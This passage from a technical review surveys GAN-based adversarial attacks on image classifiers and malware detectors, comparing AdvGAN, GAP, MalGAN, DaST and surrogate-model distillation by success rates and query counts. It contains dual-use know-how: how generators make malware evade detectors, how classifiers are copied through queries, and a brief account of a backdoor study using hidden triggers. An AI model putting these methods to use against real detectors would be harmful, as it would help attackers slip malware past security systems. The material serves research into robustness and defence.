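| VGG-16 | 66.9% (30.0%) | 80.8% (17.7%) | 88.5% (10.6%) |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% (28.8%) | 84.1% (14.6%) | 90.7% (8.6%) |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% (13.7%) | 98.3% (1.7%) | 99.5% (0.5%) |

Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 10 succeeded 89.1% of the time on average across ten randomly chosen target classes. The generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image. AdvGAN succeeded every time against the same network with about a quarter of that budget, but it was tested on 100 images rather than 50,000. The two methods also differ in too many ways for their success rates to show what the discriminator contributed.

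With a perturbation budget of 10, GAP's universal perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, VGG-19 on 80.1% and Inception-v3 on 82.7%. Targeted universal perturbations succeeded less often, averaging 52.0% over ten target classes on Inception-v3.

On VGG-16, the universal pattern did better than the image-specific perturbations, which reached 80.8%. A generator that receives the image could ignore it and output the universal pattern, so it should be able to do at least as well. The lower rate shows that training did not find the best generator, even with full access to the target.

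### Does the discriminator help?

Xiao and colleagues tested their choice of losses on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The success rate was 86.2% with the fooling loss and a plain penalty on the perturbation's norm. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised it to 91.1%, probably because the plain penalty keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough. Adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%, the same as Model C's rate in the main results.

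The discriminator thus cut the share of failures from 8.9% to 1.7%. It is not obvious why a loss for realism would help to fool a classifier whose gradients are available. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN may succeed because its examples are closer to real images. However, removing one loss also changes the balance between the others, and they don't report adjusting the weights to compensate.

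Poursaeed and colleagues had the opposite experience with a discriminator, but they call the results only "sub-optimal", give no figures and don't specify whether the fooling rate or something else got worse. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- Poursaeed and colleagues make the remark about universal perturbations, whereas AdvGAN makes a new perturbation for each image.
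- GAP scales every perturbation to fit the budget. A discriminator isn't needed to keep the perturbation small, and its loss can pull the generator away from the most effective pattern. AdvGAN's training relies on penalties instead.
- AdvGAN's test used handwritten digits and a budget of 0.3, or about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale. GAP's experiments used photographs and, in most cases, a budget of 10.

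Lu and colleagues argue that a discriminator is redundant if the perturbation is small enough, because fooling a discriminator is not the same as fooling a person. Their attack trains a generator without a discriminator to change the direction of the target's internal feature vector and to concentrate the perturbation on the main object in the image. On Imagenette, it reduced the accuracy of all five networks to between 8.5% and 19.2%, though AdvGAN did better on DenseNet121. Because they also changed the generator and the fooling loss, their results do not isolate the effect of removing the discriminator.

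Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*. They trained a variant of AdvGAN against FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and then retrained it without the discriminator. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) reports a similar comparison for a generator that writes whole film reviews to fool a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The table compares the success rates from both papers with AdvGAN's.

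| Task | With discriminator | Without discriminator | Other effects of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (AdvGAN) | 98.3% | 91.1% | none reported |
| Face recognition | 98% | 98% | success after blurring fell from 87% to 59% |
| Film reviews, RT collection | 90.2% | 94.1% | valid texts fell from 75% to 15% |
| Film reviews, IMDB collection | 93.9% | 94.3% | valid texts fell from 73% to 12% |

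In the face-recognition test, training without the discriminator took 15 minutes per pass through the data instead of 20, and it was more stable. Merrigan and Smeaton also found that their discriminator gave both altered and unaltered images a probability of about 0.5. They conclude that it had not learned to detect altered images and so could not have taught the generator to hide them. But a discriminator also outputs 0.5 when a GAN's training has fully succeeded, so this result alone cannot show which happened. The large difference after blurring is hard to explain if the discriminator did nothing, although with only one model of each kind it could be due to chance. The results without a discriminator also got worse quickly when they allowed larger changes to the pixels.

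For the film reviews, removing the discriminator raised the success rate slightly but made most of the texts useless. A generator asked for a positive review that the classifier would call negative could simply insert words such as "bad", and the classifier's answer would then be correct. A high success rate therefore means little without the discriminator, which had kept the true label intact.

The discriminator matters even more when the attacker aims to imitate real data. *SpoC* (2019) alters synthetic images so that a classifier attributes them to a particular camera model. Without the discriminator, the attack succeeded 48.13% of the time against one classifier and less than 15% against three others, the worst results of any version tested.

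Two studies also support keeping the discriminator, but neither concerns ordinary attacks on classifiers. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) targets face-swapping programs. It found that the discriminator made the altered photographs look much better, but it compared only image quality, not attack success. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) concerns backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished classifier responds to a hidden trigger. When the researchers replaced the discriminator with an $L_\infty$ limit, the attack stopped working. The generator seemed to exploit a helper network used in its training instead of learning a trigger that also worked on the victim classifier.

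On this evidence, a discriminator is most useful when nothing else keeps the input legitimate, as with the film reviews. If a strict pixel budget already preserves the true label, the main evidence for using one is AdvGAN's single MNIST test. In the face-recognition test, the discriminator did not increase success before blurring. AdvGAN's successors keep the discriminator but control the size of the perturbation more tightly. Xie and colleagues write that AdvGAN often changes the image too much. Zhang and colleagues use a generator that alters the image in several steps, and they penalise both the size of each step and the total distance from the original.

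### Why these rates are a ceiling

A generator trained on the target learns to fool the same classifier it will be used against, whereas training on a surrogate helps only to the extent that the two classifiers respond alike. AdvGAN's 94.7% on ResNet-32 is therefore roughly the most that a transfer attack could achieve on that network with the same kind of generator and the same budget. This limit is approximate because training can fail even with full access, as it did on Imagenette.

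The highest success rate an attack can reach also depends on the target. Merrigan and Smeaton's generator, trained with a discriminator on FaceNet, fooled FaceNet 98% of the time and VGGFace, a recogniser not used in training, 99% of the time. VGGFace may be easier to fool, but only training a generator on VGGFace could establish the highest success rate for that network.

The attack usually succeeds much less often on a new classifier than on the one the generator was trained on. One of GAP's universal patterns fooled VGG-16, its training target, 93.9% of the time but ResNet-152 only 52.2%. In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained AdvGAN generators on five ImageNet classifiers in turn and tested them on others, some with defences. Average success rates ranged from 7.9% to 39.8%, even with a perturbation budget of 16.

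One possible reason for such drops is that the fooling loss in AdvGAN's experiments reaches zero as soon as the chosen class leads by any margin. An altered image can therefore end up just past the target's decision boundary, where another classifier with a slightly different boundary may still label it correctly. The best settings can also differ between the two goals. Xie and colleagues trained separate versions of their generator for the highest success on the known target and for transfer, using different perturbation budgets during training.

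## What does the attacker gain by querying the target?

An attacker who can query the target can find out where the surrogate's predictions differ from the target's, then retrain the surrogate to match. Querying one of AdvGAN's MNIST targets with adversarial images as well as ordinary ones raised the attack's success rate from 30.7% to 93.4%. The number of queries needed ranges from hundreds to tens of millions and depends heavily on how much data the attacker already has.

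### Static and dynamic distillation

The target's answers contain no gradient, so AdvGAN's black-box attacker backpropagates the generator's loss through a distilled surrogate $f$. In static distillation, Xiao and colleagues fit the surrogate once, on ordinary images, by minimising its average cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x))$ with the target $b$. They then freeze the surrogate and train the generator against it without querying the target, using the same three losses as in the semi-white-box attack.

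The weakness of this method is that the surrogate has only learned to match the target on ordinary images. The generator is trained to produce images that the surrogate mislabels, and to a classifier these differ from anything in the surrogate's training set. Two networks can give the same label to nearly every ordinary digit and still respond differently to the altered ones.

Dynamic distillation therefore alternates between two steps. In round $i$, the attacker:

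1. keeps the surrogate $f_{i-1}$ fixed and trains the generator and discriminator against it,

$$G_i, D_i = \arg\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{adv}^{f_{i-1}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{hinge};$$

2. keeps the generator fixed, queries the target on the new adversarial images, and refits the surrogate to the answers. With $x' = x + G_i(x)$ for the altered image, the new surrogate $f_i$ is the network $f$ that minimises

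$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x)) + \mathcal{H}(f(x'), b(x'))\big].$$

The first term in step 2 preserves the agreement on ordinary images. The second corrects the surrogate on the images the generator has just produced. Each network starts the round with its weights from the previous round.

An attack that fails against the target can still help the attacker improve the surrogate. Suppose the generator alters an image of a 3 so that the surrogate gives it a probability of 0.8 of being an 8 and 0.2 of being a 3. The target gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so it still labels the image correctly. The cross-entropy between the two outputs is 1.47. After the surrogate is refitted, it gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.44. The surrogate now also labels the image a 3, so the generator's fooling loss on this image rises from zero to a positive value.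 The generator must then find a different change that fools the refitted surrogate, which is now closer to the target.

The table compares both versions against a generator trained on the target itself. All the attacks are targeted, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation | Generator trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
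| MNIST, Model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, Model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, Model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

On MNIST, the dynamic attack came within four to seven points of the attack with full access. On CIFAR-10, it made an even larger difference but still fell 16 to 18 points short of the attack with full access.

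The dynamic surrogate trains on the kind of image that matters for the attack, and it also trains on more images. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, because Xiao and colleagues don't test a static surrogate with the same number of extra ordinary images. They also don't report how many queries either version used. The dynamic surrogate could need many more. With 50,000 images, querying the target on one altered version of each would take 50,000 queries per pass through the data.

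### Does the attack still rely on transfer?

The adversarial examples in Xiao and colleagues' black-box attack must still carry over from the surrogate to the target, even though they say the attack doesn't depend on transferability. Their claim makes more sense if "transferability" means the tendency of independently trained classifiers to make the same mistakes. A dynamic attacker doesn't have to rely on this tendency, because in every round they test the generator's outputs on the target and use the results to correct the surrogate.

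The attack transfers less reliably with static distillation than with dynamic distillation, because the static surrogate poorly predicts the target's behaviour on altered images. Even with dynamic distillation, the attack succeeds less often than one with full access to the target, which suggests that the surrogate still differs from the target in ways that affect transfer.

AdvGAN and the earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues both keep retraining the surrogate on the target's answers. They differ mainly in the images used to query the target. AdvGAN's attacker uses the generator's own adversarial examples, while Papernot's uses images made specifically to train the surrogate. The two methods are therefore more alike than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they say that Papernot's attack, unlike theirs, still relies on transferability.

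### What knowing the architecture is worth

The surrogate in AdvGAN's black-box experiments on MNIST had the same architecture as Model C. The attack on Model C therefore uses knowledge of the target's architecture that a true black-box attacker would lack, which makes it grey-box under some of the definitions above.

With static distillation, the attack success rate was 87.3% on Model C, 66.6% on Model B and 30.7% on Model A. With dynamic distillation, the three rates were within four percentage points of each other. This suggests that matching the target's architecture helps a lot when the surrogate has trained only on ordinary images, and that queries on adversarial images can largely make up for a mismatch. Three targets are too few to be sure, since Models A and B might be harder to attack from any surrogate.

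Papernot and colleagues tested the effect more directly, with nine surrogate architectures against one MNIST target. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, 75.74% of the adversarial examples transferred from the surrogate that had the same architecture as the target. The rates for the other eight ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. They describe the influence of architecture as limited, because even a poorly matched surrogate gave a usable attack. The matching surrogate still did about ten percentage points better than the next best.

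### MalGAN: the same loop with malware

Hu and Tan had used a similar loop the year before in MalGAN. Their generator works on a list of 160 yes-or-no features that record which system functions a program calls. It takes a malicious program's list and some random numbers, and returns a version with extra features switched on. The random numbers let it produce several versions of the same list. It never switches a feature off, because removing a function the program needs could break the program.

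The surrogate detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce the real detector's classifications. It trains on harmless programs and the generator's latest outputs, using the labels the real detector gives them, not their true labels. If the real detector classifies a malicious program as harmless, the surrogate learns to do the same. The generator learns to produce outputs that the surrogate rates as less likely to be malicious.

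MalGAN trains its generator against the surrogate instead of a discriminator that compares generated examples with real ones. Nothing in the generator's loss limits how many features it adds.

The detectors were a random forest, a logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine, a neural network, and a vote among all five. The table shows the share of malicious test programs that each one detected. MalGAN and the detector had the same training set in the shared-data column, and separate samples from the same collection in the separate-data column.

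| Detector | Before the attack (shared / separate) | After, shared data | After, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% / 94.95% | 0.19% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% / 91.81% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% / 91.97% | 0.16% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% / 92.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% / 94.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 95.64% / 94.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

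Using separate training data made the attack harder only against the two detectors built from decision trees. Hu and Tan explain that logistic regression and support vector machines are structurally similar to neural networks, so a neural surrogate can fit them closely, whereas trees divide the inputs differently. But even the decision tree missed almost 98% of the altered malware. An attacker who could query the detector throughout training therefore gained little from also having the detector's training data.

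Hu and Tan also compared MalGAN with an attack that adds one feature at a time, using the gradients of a surrogate fitted to the random forest to choose each feature. When they fitted the surrogate only once, the random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered programs in the test set. When they retrained it on the altered programs after every step, detection fell to 46.18% on the training programs but was still 90.12% on the test programs.

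Retraining the surrogate made the gradient attack more effective only on the programs it had queried, not on new ones. MalGAN's generator reduced detection to nearly zero on both. Hu and Tan attribute the difference to the generator's ability to learn more complex changes. MalGAN may also have added more features to each program, since nothing in its loss discouraged this. Hu and Tan don't compare the two attacks at an equal number of changes.

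Continued access lets an attacker adapt when the detector is updated. In a last experiment, the researchers retrained the random forest on MalGAN's outputs, and it then detected all of them. Training MalGAN for one more pass against the updated detector brought detection back to zero, and this happened in each of ten rounds. An attacker who had lost access after the first round would have been left with malware that the new detector always caught.

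### Objections to MalGAN and later replies

MalGAN's near-perfect results depend on conditions that real attackers may not meet. The attacker must know the detector's features, which Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, count among the unrealistic assumptions that limit the attack's use against real detectors. Training can also take more than three million queries.

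A more basic objection is that MalGAN outputs a list of features, not a program. Unlike the pixels from an image generator, which are the image itself, the list only describes a program. Someone would still have to build a program that matches it, runs and does the same harm as the original. The detection rates in the table depend on this always being possible.

Aryal and colleagues describe several later attacks that relax some of these conditions:

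- Kawai and colleagues (2019) trained the generator on a single malicious program, which they considered more realistic than training on many at once. They also widened the feature list to all the system functions that the programs used, and ran the detector separately, so that their attack received only its verdicts.
- Castro and colleagues (2019) changed the bytes of Windows program files instead of a feature list, and their method returned valid files. The altered files evaded the detector under attack and also transferred to others.
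- Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked MalConv, a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes as its input, with a system called GAPGAN. All of their altered files evaded it, although the added data amounted to only 2.5%.
- Li and colleagues (2020), who worked on Android malware, found MalGAN less effective when a separate filter screened out adversarial examples before they reached the detector. They added a second discriminator that learns to tell adversarial programs from normal ones, so that the generator would learn to get past the filter as well.

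The attacks on bytes most directly address the objection about feature lists. GAPGAN also removes the need to discover a detector's hand-picked features, but partly because MalConv doesn't have any. The attacker would face that problem again if a detector combined raw bytes with, for example, a record of the program's behaviour. None of these changes is meant to reduce the number of queries.

### Surrogates for an attacker without data

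The attackers so far all began with some real inputs: ordinary images for AdvGAN, programs for MalGAN, and about a hundred digits for the attack by Papernot and colleagues. For some tasks, such as medical diagnosis, real inputs may be hard to get. In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could train a surrogate without real data.

The DaST method uses a GAN to generate training images for the surrogate, whereas AdvGAN uses one to generate adversarial examples. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the trained surrogate with an ordinary gradient attack.

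The generator turns random noise $z$ and a requested class $n$ into an image $\hat{x} = G(z, n)$. The attacker queries the target on this image and measures the distance $d$ between the answers of the target and the surrogate. If the target returns scores, $d$ is the size of the difference between the two sets of scores. If it returns only a label, $d$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy for that label. The surrogate trains to reduce $d$, and the generator trains to reduce

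$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d} + 0.2\, \ell(f(G(z, n)), n).$$

The first term is 1 when the target and the surrogate agree completely and falls towards zero as they disagree more. It therefore rewards the generator for finding images on which they disagree, which are the images the surrogate can learn most from.

The second term is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the requested class. Without it, the generator might keep producing images from a few classes, and the surrogate would learn little about the rest. For the same reason, the generator has a separate branch for each class. Ideally, the cross-entropy would be computed from the target's output, but that would require the target's gradient, so Zhou and colleagues use the surrogate's output.

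The missing gradient is a general problem for these methods, because the best way to change a generated image depends on both networks. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes one solution, training several surrogates and rewarding the generator for images on which they disagree, which requires only gradients the attacker has.

Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with a surrogate trained on real data without querying the target. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks with BIM (an iterative gradient attack also called I-FGSM) on images the target had labelled correctly.

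| Target | Real training data, no queries | DaST, target returns scores | DaST, target returns labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| MNIST model hosted on Microsoft Azure | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

When the target returned scores, querying it fully made up for the lack of data. The CIFAR-10 result slightly overstates how well DaST did, since its perturbations were about 17% larger on average than those from the surrogate trained on real data. When the target returned only labels, DaST did much worse than a surrogate trained on real data against both of the researchers' own networks. An attacker who has the target's training data but can't query the target may therefore do better than one who can query it but has no data.

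On Azure, the DaST version that used only labels did better than the one that used scores. The target was an example model from a tutorial and labelled only 91.93% of ordinary digits correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the surrogate trained on scores overfitted because the target was so simple. The result is unusual. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared labels with scores found that scores produced the better copy.

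The surrogate's architecture also mattered when the attacker had no data. Among surrogates trained on the scores of a VGG-16 target, BIM examples from VGG-13 succeeded 93.13% of the time, compared with 59.71% for ResNet-50 and 31.70% for ResNet-18. The table lists the ResNet-50 result, so the success rate would have been far higher if the attacker had happened to choose a network from the target's own family.

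### A good copy isn't always a good surrogate

A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples will transfer. On CIFAR-10, the DaST surrogate trained on scores labelled only 25.15% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. But its adversarial examples fooled the target as often as those from a network trained on the real data.

Papernot and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. They trained one surrogate from 150 MNIST images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, then used both to attack the classifier hosted by MetaMind. The surrogates' accuracies were 81.20% and 67.00%, but their transfer rates were closer, at 84.24% and 78.72%. In a test with traffic signs, adversarial examples from the least accurate of three surrogates transferred about as well as those from the others or better.

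Oliynyk and colleagues trained surrogates that agreed with their CIFAR-10 targets on most test images, yet only 0% to 16% of the adversarial examples made with those surrogates transferred. Their choice of attack, DeepFool, probably contributed. It looks for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to keep the example from fooling the target.

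A surrogate can misclassify many ordinary images and still give roughly the right direction from an image to the nearest decision boundary. An adversarial example depends on that direction and on the distance to the boundary, while accuracy is an average over ordinary images, most of which lie far from any boundary.

### How many queries does it take?

The table sets the main query-based attacks side by side. The targets and perturbation sizes differ, so only large differences mean much.

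| Attack | Attacker's own data | Target returns | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression surrogate, MNIST model on Amazon | 100 digits | labels | 800 | 96.19% success |
| Neural surrogate, same model | 100 digits | labels | 800 | 87.44% success |
| Neural surrogate, same model | 100 digits | labels | 6,400 | 96.78% success |
| DaST, MNIST model on Azure | none | scores | 2 million | 96.42% success |
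| DaST, MNIST model on Azure | none | labels | 20 million | 98.35% success |
| MalGAN | about 32,000 malicious programs, plus harmless ones | labels | over 3 million | 0% to 2% detected |

A small sample of real data can apparently save an attacker a huge number of queries. The MNIST models hosted on Amazon and Azure were both simple and had almost the same accuracy, about 92%. An attacker who started with a hundred real digits needed 800 queries to reach a success rate above 96% on one of them. An attacker with no real data needed 2 million queries to reach a similar rate on the other, and the label-only version of this attack took 20 million to converge.

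Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of queries the attacker needs. Their basic method doubles the set of images every round, so 100 images become 102,400 after ten rounds. In their reduced version, the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by only 400 images per round, derived from a random sample of the existing set. Ten rounds of this version take 3,600 queries. Against the Amazon model, six rounds took 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, and the success rate with a neural surrogate fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%. The researchers also alternated the direction of the steps that create new images, which made the surrogate more accurate.

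Whether a surrogate saves queries depends on how many adversarial examples the attacker wants. Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with the boundary attack, which uses no surrogate and refines each image through repeated queries to the target. The boundary attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations of about the same size, and took 671 queries per image on average. Label-only DaST uses 20 million queries, enough for the boundary attack to produce about 30,000 images at that rate. For fewer images, the boundary attack would need fewer queries. If the target returned scores, DaST would use 2 million queries, and the two methods would be equal at about 3,000 images.

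Later methods are designed to get more from each query. *DST* and *IDEAL*, both from 2022, attacked MNIST models on Azure, as DaST had. *DST* adapts the surrogate's structure to the target during training and reports higher success rates than competing methods. The surrogate in *IDEAL* reached more than 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries, but that is its accuracy on ordinary digits, not the success rate of an attack.

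*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) attributes the wasted queries in earlier methods to generated images that the surrogate already classifies with confidence, because the answers do little to improve it. The proposed method generates more images that the surrogate is unsure about, and its adversarial examples transferred more often in most tests despite fewer queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* addresses the waste that occurs because the generator's images keep changing in character during training. Its method trains the generator to retain features that stay useful from one round to the next.

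Copying a classifier of photographs still takes many more queries than copying a classifier of digits. Oliynyk and colleagues list the query counts of earlier data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and most lie between 1 million and 30 million. A common figure is 20 million, or 400 queries for every image in the target's training set. One method that used 8 million queries produced a copy that was 91.24% accurate when the target returned scores and 84.51% accurate when it returned labels.

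Their own experiments show how much the attacker's data is worth when the number of queries is fixed. They made 10,000 label-only queries to a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 93.61%, using three sources of images:

| Images used for the queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The target's own training data | 93.05% |
| CINIC-10, a different collection with the same ten classes | 85.85% |
| Artificial images from a diffusion model | 78.51% |

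A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and public ones can produce a picture from a short description. An attacker can therefore get plausible images without training a GAN against the target. The copy in the last row was less accurate than the best earlier copies but took hundreds of times fewer queries.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, used the same idea for adversarial examples. They generated 200,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a church" and trained a surrogate on them, with the prompts as labels, before querying the target. The attacker needs to know the target's class names but has no real images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 label-only queries, a budget of 8 and untargeted BIM attacks.

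| How the attacker trained the surrogate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Papernot's method | 10.76% |
| DaST | 11.94% |
| DFME, another data-free method with a GAN | 19.54% |
| TEBA, a later data-free method designed to save queries | 55.43% |
| Images from a diffusion model | 70.79% |

Papernot's method had a low success rate on small photographs, even with nearly 200 times as many queries as the 800 it used on MNIST. Its success on MNIST is therefore limited evidence of how well it works elsewhere, since digits are simple and the MNIST attacks allowed much larger perturbations. The rate for DaST is also well below the 28.42% that Zhou and colleagues reported using labels on CIFAR-10. They attacked a different target and trained until convergence, while Shi and colleagues stopped every method at 150,000 queries, a limit that suits methods designed to need few queries.

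It's not clear how much of the diffusion-based attack's success came from the queries. The surrogate was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the first query, and 200,000 queries raised its accuracy only to 87.86%. During training on the artificial images, the attack success rate rose for about the first five passes and then declined, even though accuracy kept improving. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping early if the aim is to attack the target rather than copy it. Most of the surrogate's accuracy came from the diffusion model, which had learned from a very large collection of images, so the attack is "data-free" only in that the attacker didn't have to collect any.

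## How well does a generator fool a classifier it has never touched?

Generators have fooled classifiers that played no part in training and received no queries at rates ranging from little more than random noise achieves to about 99%. The rate depends a lot on the surrogate, the classifier the generator was trained against. Generators trained against one ImageNet classifier often fool another, while those trained against a chest X-ray classifier fool the same targets far less often. The attacks in this section are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

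### One universal pattern, three networks

Poursaeed and colleagues tested how well GAP's universal perturbations transfer between classifiers. They trained each generator against one ImageNet classifier and tried its perturbation on others, using all 50,000 validation images. The table shows the fooling rates, including those on the classifiers used in training.

| Generator trained against | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
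|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The VGG-16 pattern's fooling rate fell by about four points on VGG-19, a close relative, and by more than 40 on ResNet-152. Transfer in the opposite direction was worse, with the ResNet-152 pattern changing fewer than a third of VGG-16's labels. GAP may have struggled with ResNet-152, since its pattern fooled that network only 79.5% of the time, while the older step-by-step method from *Universal adversarial perturbations* reached 88.5% under the same limit.

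That limit was an $L_2$ norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, not a pixel budget. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, it equals a root-mean-square change of about 5 per colour value. A pixel budget of 10 allows an $L_2$ norm of up to about 3,900, nearly twice as much. But an $L_2$ limit lets the generator concentrate its changes in one place, and the VGG-16 pattern has a bird-like shape in its top left corner.

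The last row of the table comes from a generator trained against two surrogates at once. Its loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{fool,1} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{fool,2},$$

with larger weights for networks that are harder to fool. Joint training raised the rate on ResNet-152 to 54.1%, two points above the better of the single surrogates, and cost three to five points on the VGG networks. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that a generator generalises better if it has seen more models. Their test gives only weak support for this, but VGG-16 and VGG-19 are so alike that it could hardly have given more.

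### A classifier in the discriminator's place

The attack in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* also trains a generator against a frozen classifier, which Naseer and colleagues call the discriminator. Each training step has four parts:

1. The generator receives an image $x$ and outputs a whole new image $G(x)$, with no limit on the change.
2. A clipping step moves every pixel value back to within the budget $\epsilon$ of the original,

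$$x' = \min(x + \epsilon, \max(G(x), x - \epsilon)).$$

3. The surrogate scores both the clean image $x$ and the altered image $x'$.
4. The loss compares the two sets of scores, and its gradient updates the generator.

With a budget of 10, if the generator changes a pixel value from 120 to 200, clipping reduces it to 130, while a change from 120 to 123 is left as it is. Any number of pixels can therefore change by the full 10. GAP instead multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor, so a single very large change shrinks all the others.

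The training images need no labels, because the attacker can use the surrogate's prediction on each clean image as the class $y$ to move away from. This lets the attacker train on paintings that belong to no ImageNet class.

An ordinary fooling loss is the cross-entropy of the altered image's logits $a'$, which the generator tries to raise:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}.$$

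Naseer and colleagues object that this loss ignores how the surrogate responds to the clean image. Their relativistic cross-entropy first subtracts the clean image's logits $a$:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

The loss is high if the score for the true class has dropped relative to the other scores, whatever the initial scores were. The idea comes from the relativistic GAN, whose discriminator compares real images with generated ones instead of evaluating each image separately.

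### What the subtraction does to the gradient

The gradient with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude $1 - p$ for the ordinary loss and $1 - r$ for the relativistic loss. Here $p$ is the true class's softmax probability computed from the altered image's logits, and $r$ is the same probability computed from the differences between the altered and clean images' logits.

Suppose the surrogate gives a clean image scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three classes, with the true class first. At the start of training, the generator's perturbation hardly affects the scores, so the altered image also gets 8, 2 and 1. The ordinary loss has $p = 0.997$ and a gradient of about 0.003. For the relativistic loss, all three differences are zero, so $r$ is 1/3 and the gradient is 0.67, about 200 times as large. The table continues the example with invented scores.

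| Stage | Scores of the altered image | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| Partway, label still correct | 5, 4, 1 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Label now wrong | 1, 6, 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two losses differ most on images that the surrogate classifies confidently and the generator has barely affected. Once the attack succeeds, they behave almost identically. Both keep pushing the image further past the decision boundary, unlike the fooling loss in AdvGAN's experiments, which stops when the attack succeeds.

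The factor of 200 overstates the practical benefit because Naseer and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so making every gradient larger changes little. The balance between images matters more. Take a second image that the classifier is less sure of, with clean scores of 3, 2 and 1. Its ordinary gradient starts at 0.33, giving it about 100 times as much influence as the first image, whereas the relativistic loss starts both at 0.67.

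GAP's loss already corrects this imbalance, because its logarithm turns the 0.003 in the example into almost 1. So small gradients can help explain why the relativistic loss beats plain cross-entropy, but not any advantage it has over GAP.

Naseer and colleagues argue more generally that the relativistic loss gives larger gradients, even for images that the surrogate mislabels before the attack, but their formulas contain exceptions. If the clean scores are 2, 8 and 1, with the true class's score still listed first, the ordinary gradient starts at 0.998 and the relativistic one at 0.67. They also measured larger losses and gradients with the relativistic loss on VGG-16, but in a gradient attack on 100 images, not while training a generator.

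The direct test of the loss is more convincing. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152 with each loss, then measured fooling rates on four other ImageNet classifiers.

| Target | Ordinary cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% |
| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.32% | 77.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% |

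The relativistic loss added seven to nine points on every target. It also helped on unseen classes, which the researchers tested by splitting ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and training separate networks on each.

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* wanted to know why the loss works. One found the experiments sufficient but the theory lacking, and the other asked what kinds of features transfer between domains. The researchers replied with the gradient argument, which answers the first point better than the second.

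### From one ImageNet classifier to another

With a pixel budget of 10, Naseer and colleagues report these fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set:

| Surrogate | Generator's training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | paintings | 99.58% | 98.97% | 47.90% |
| VGG-16 | comics | 99.83% | 99.56% | 58.18% |
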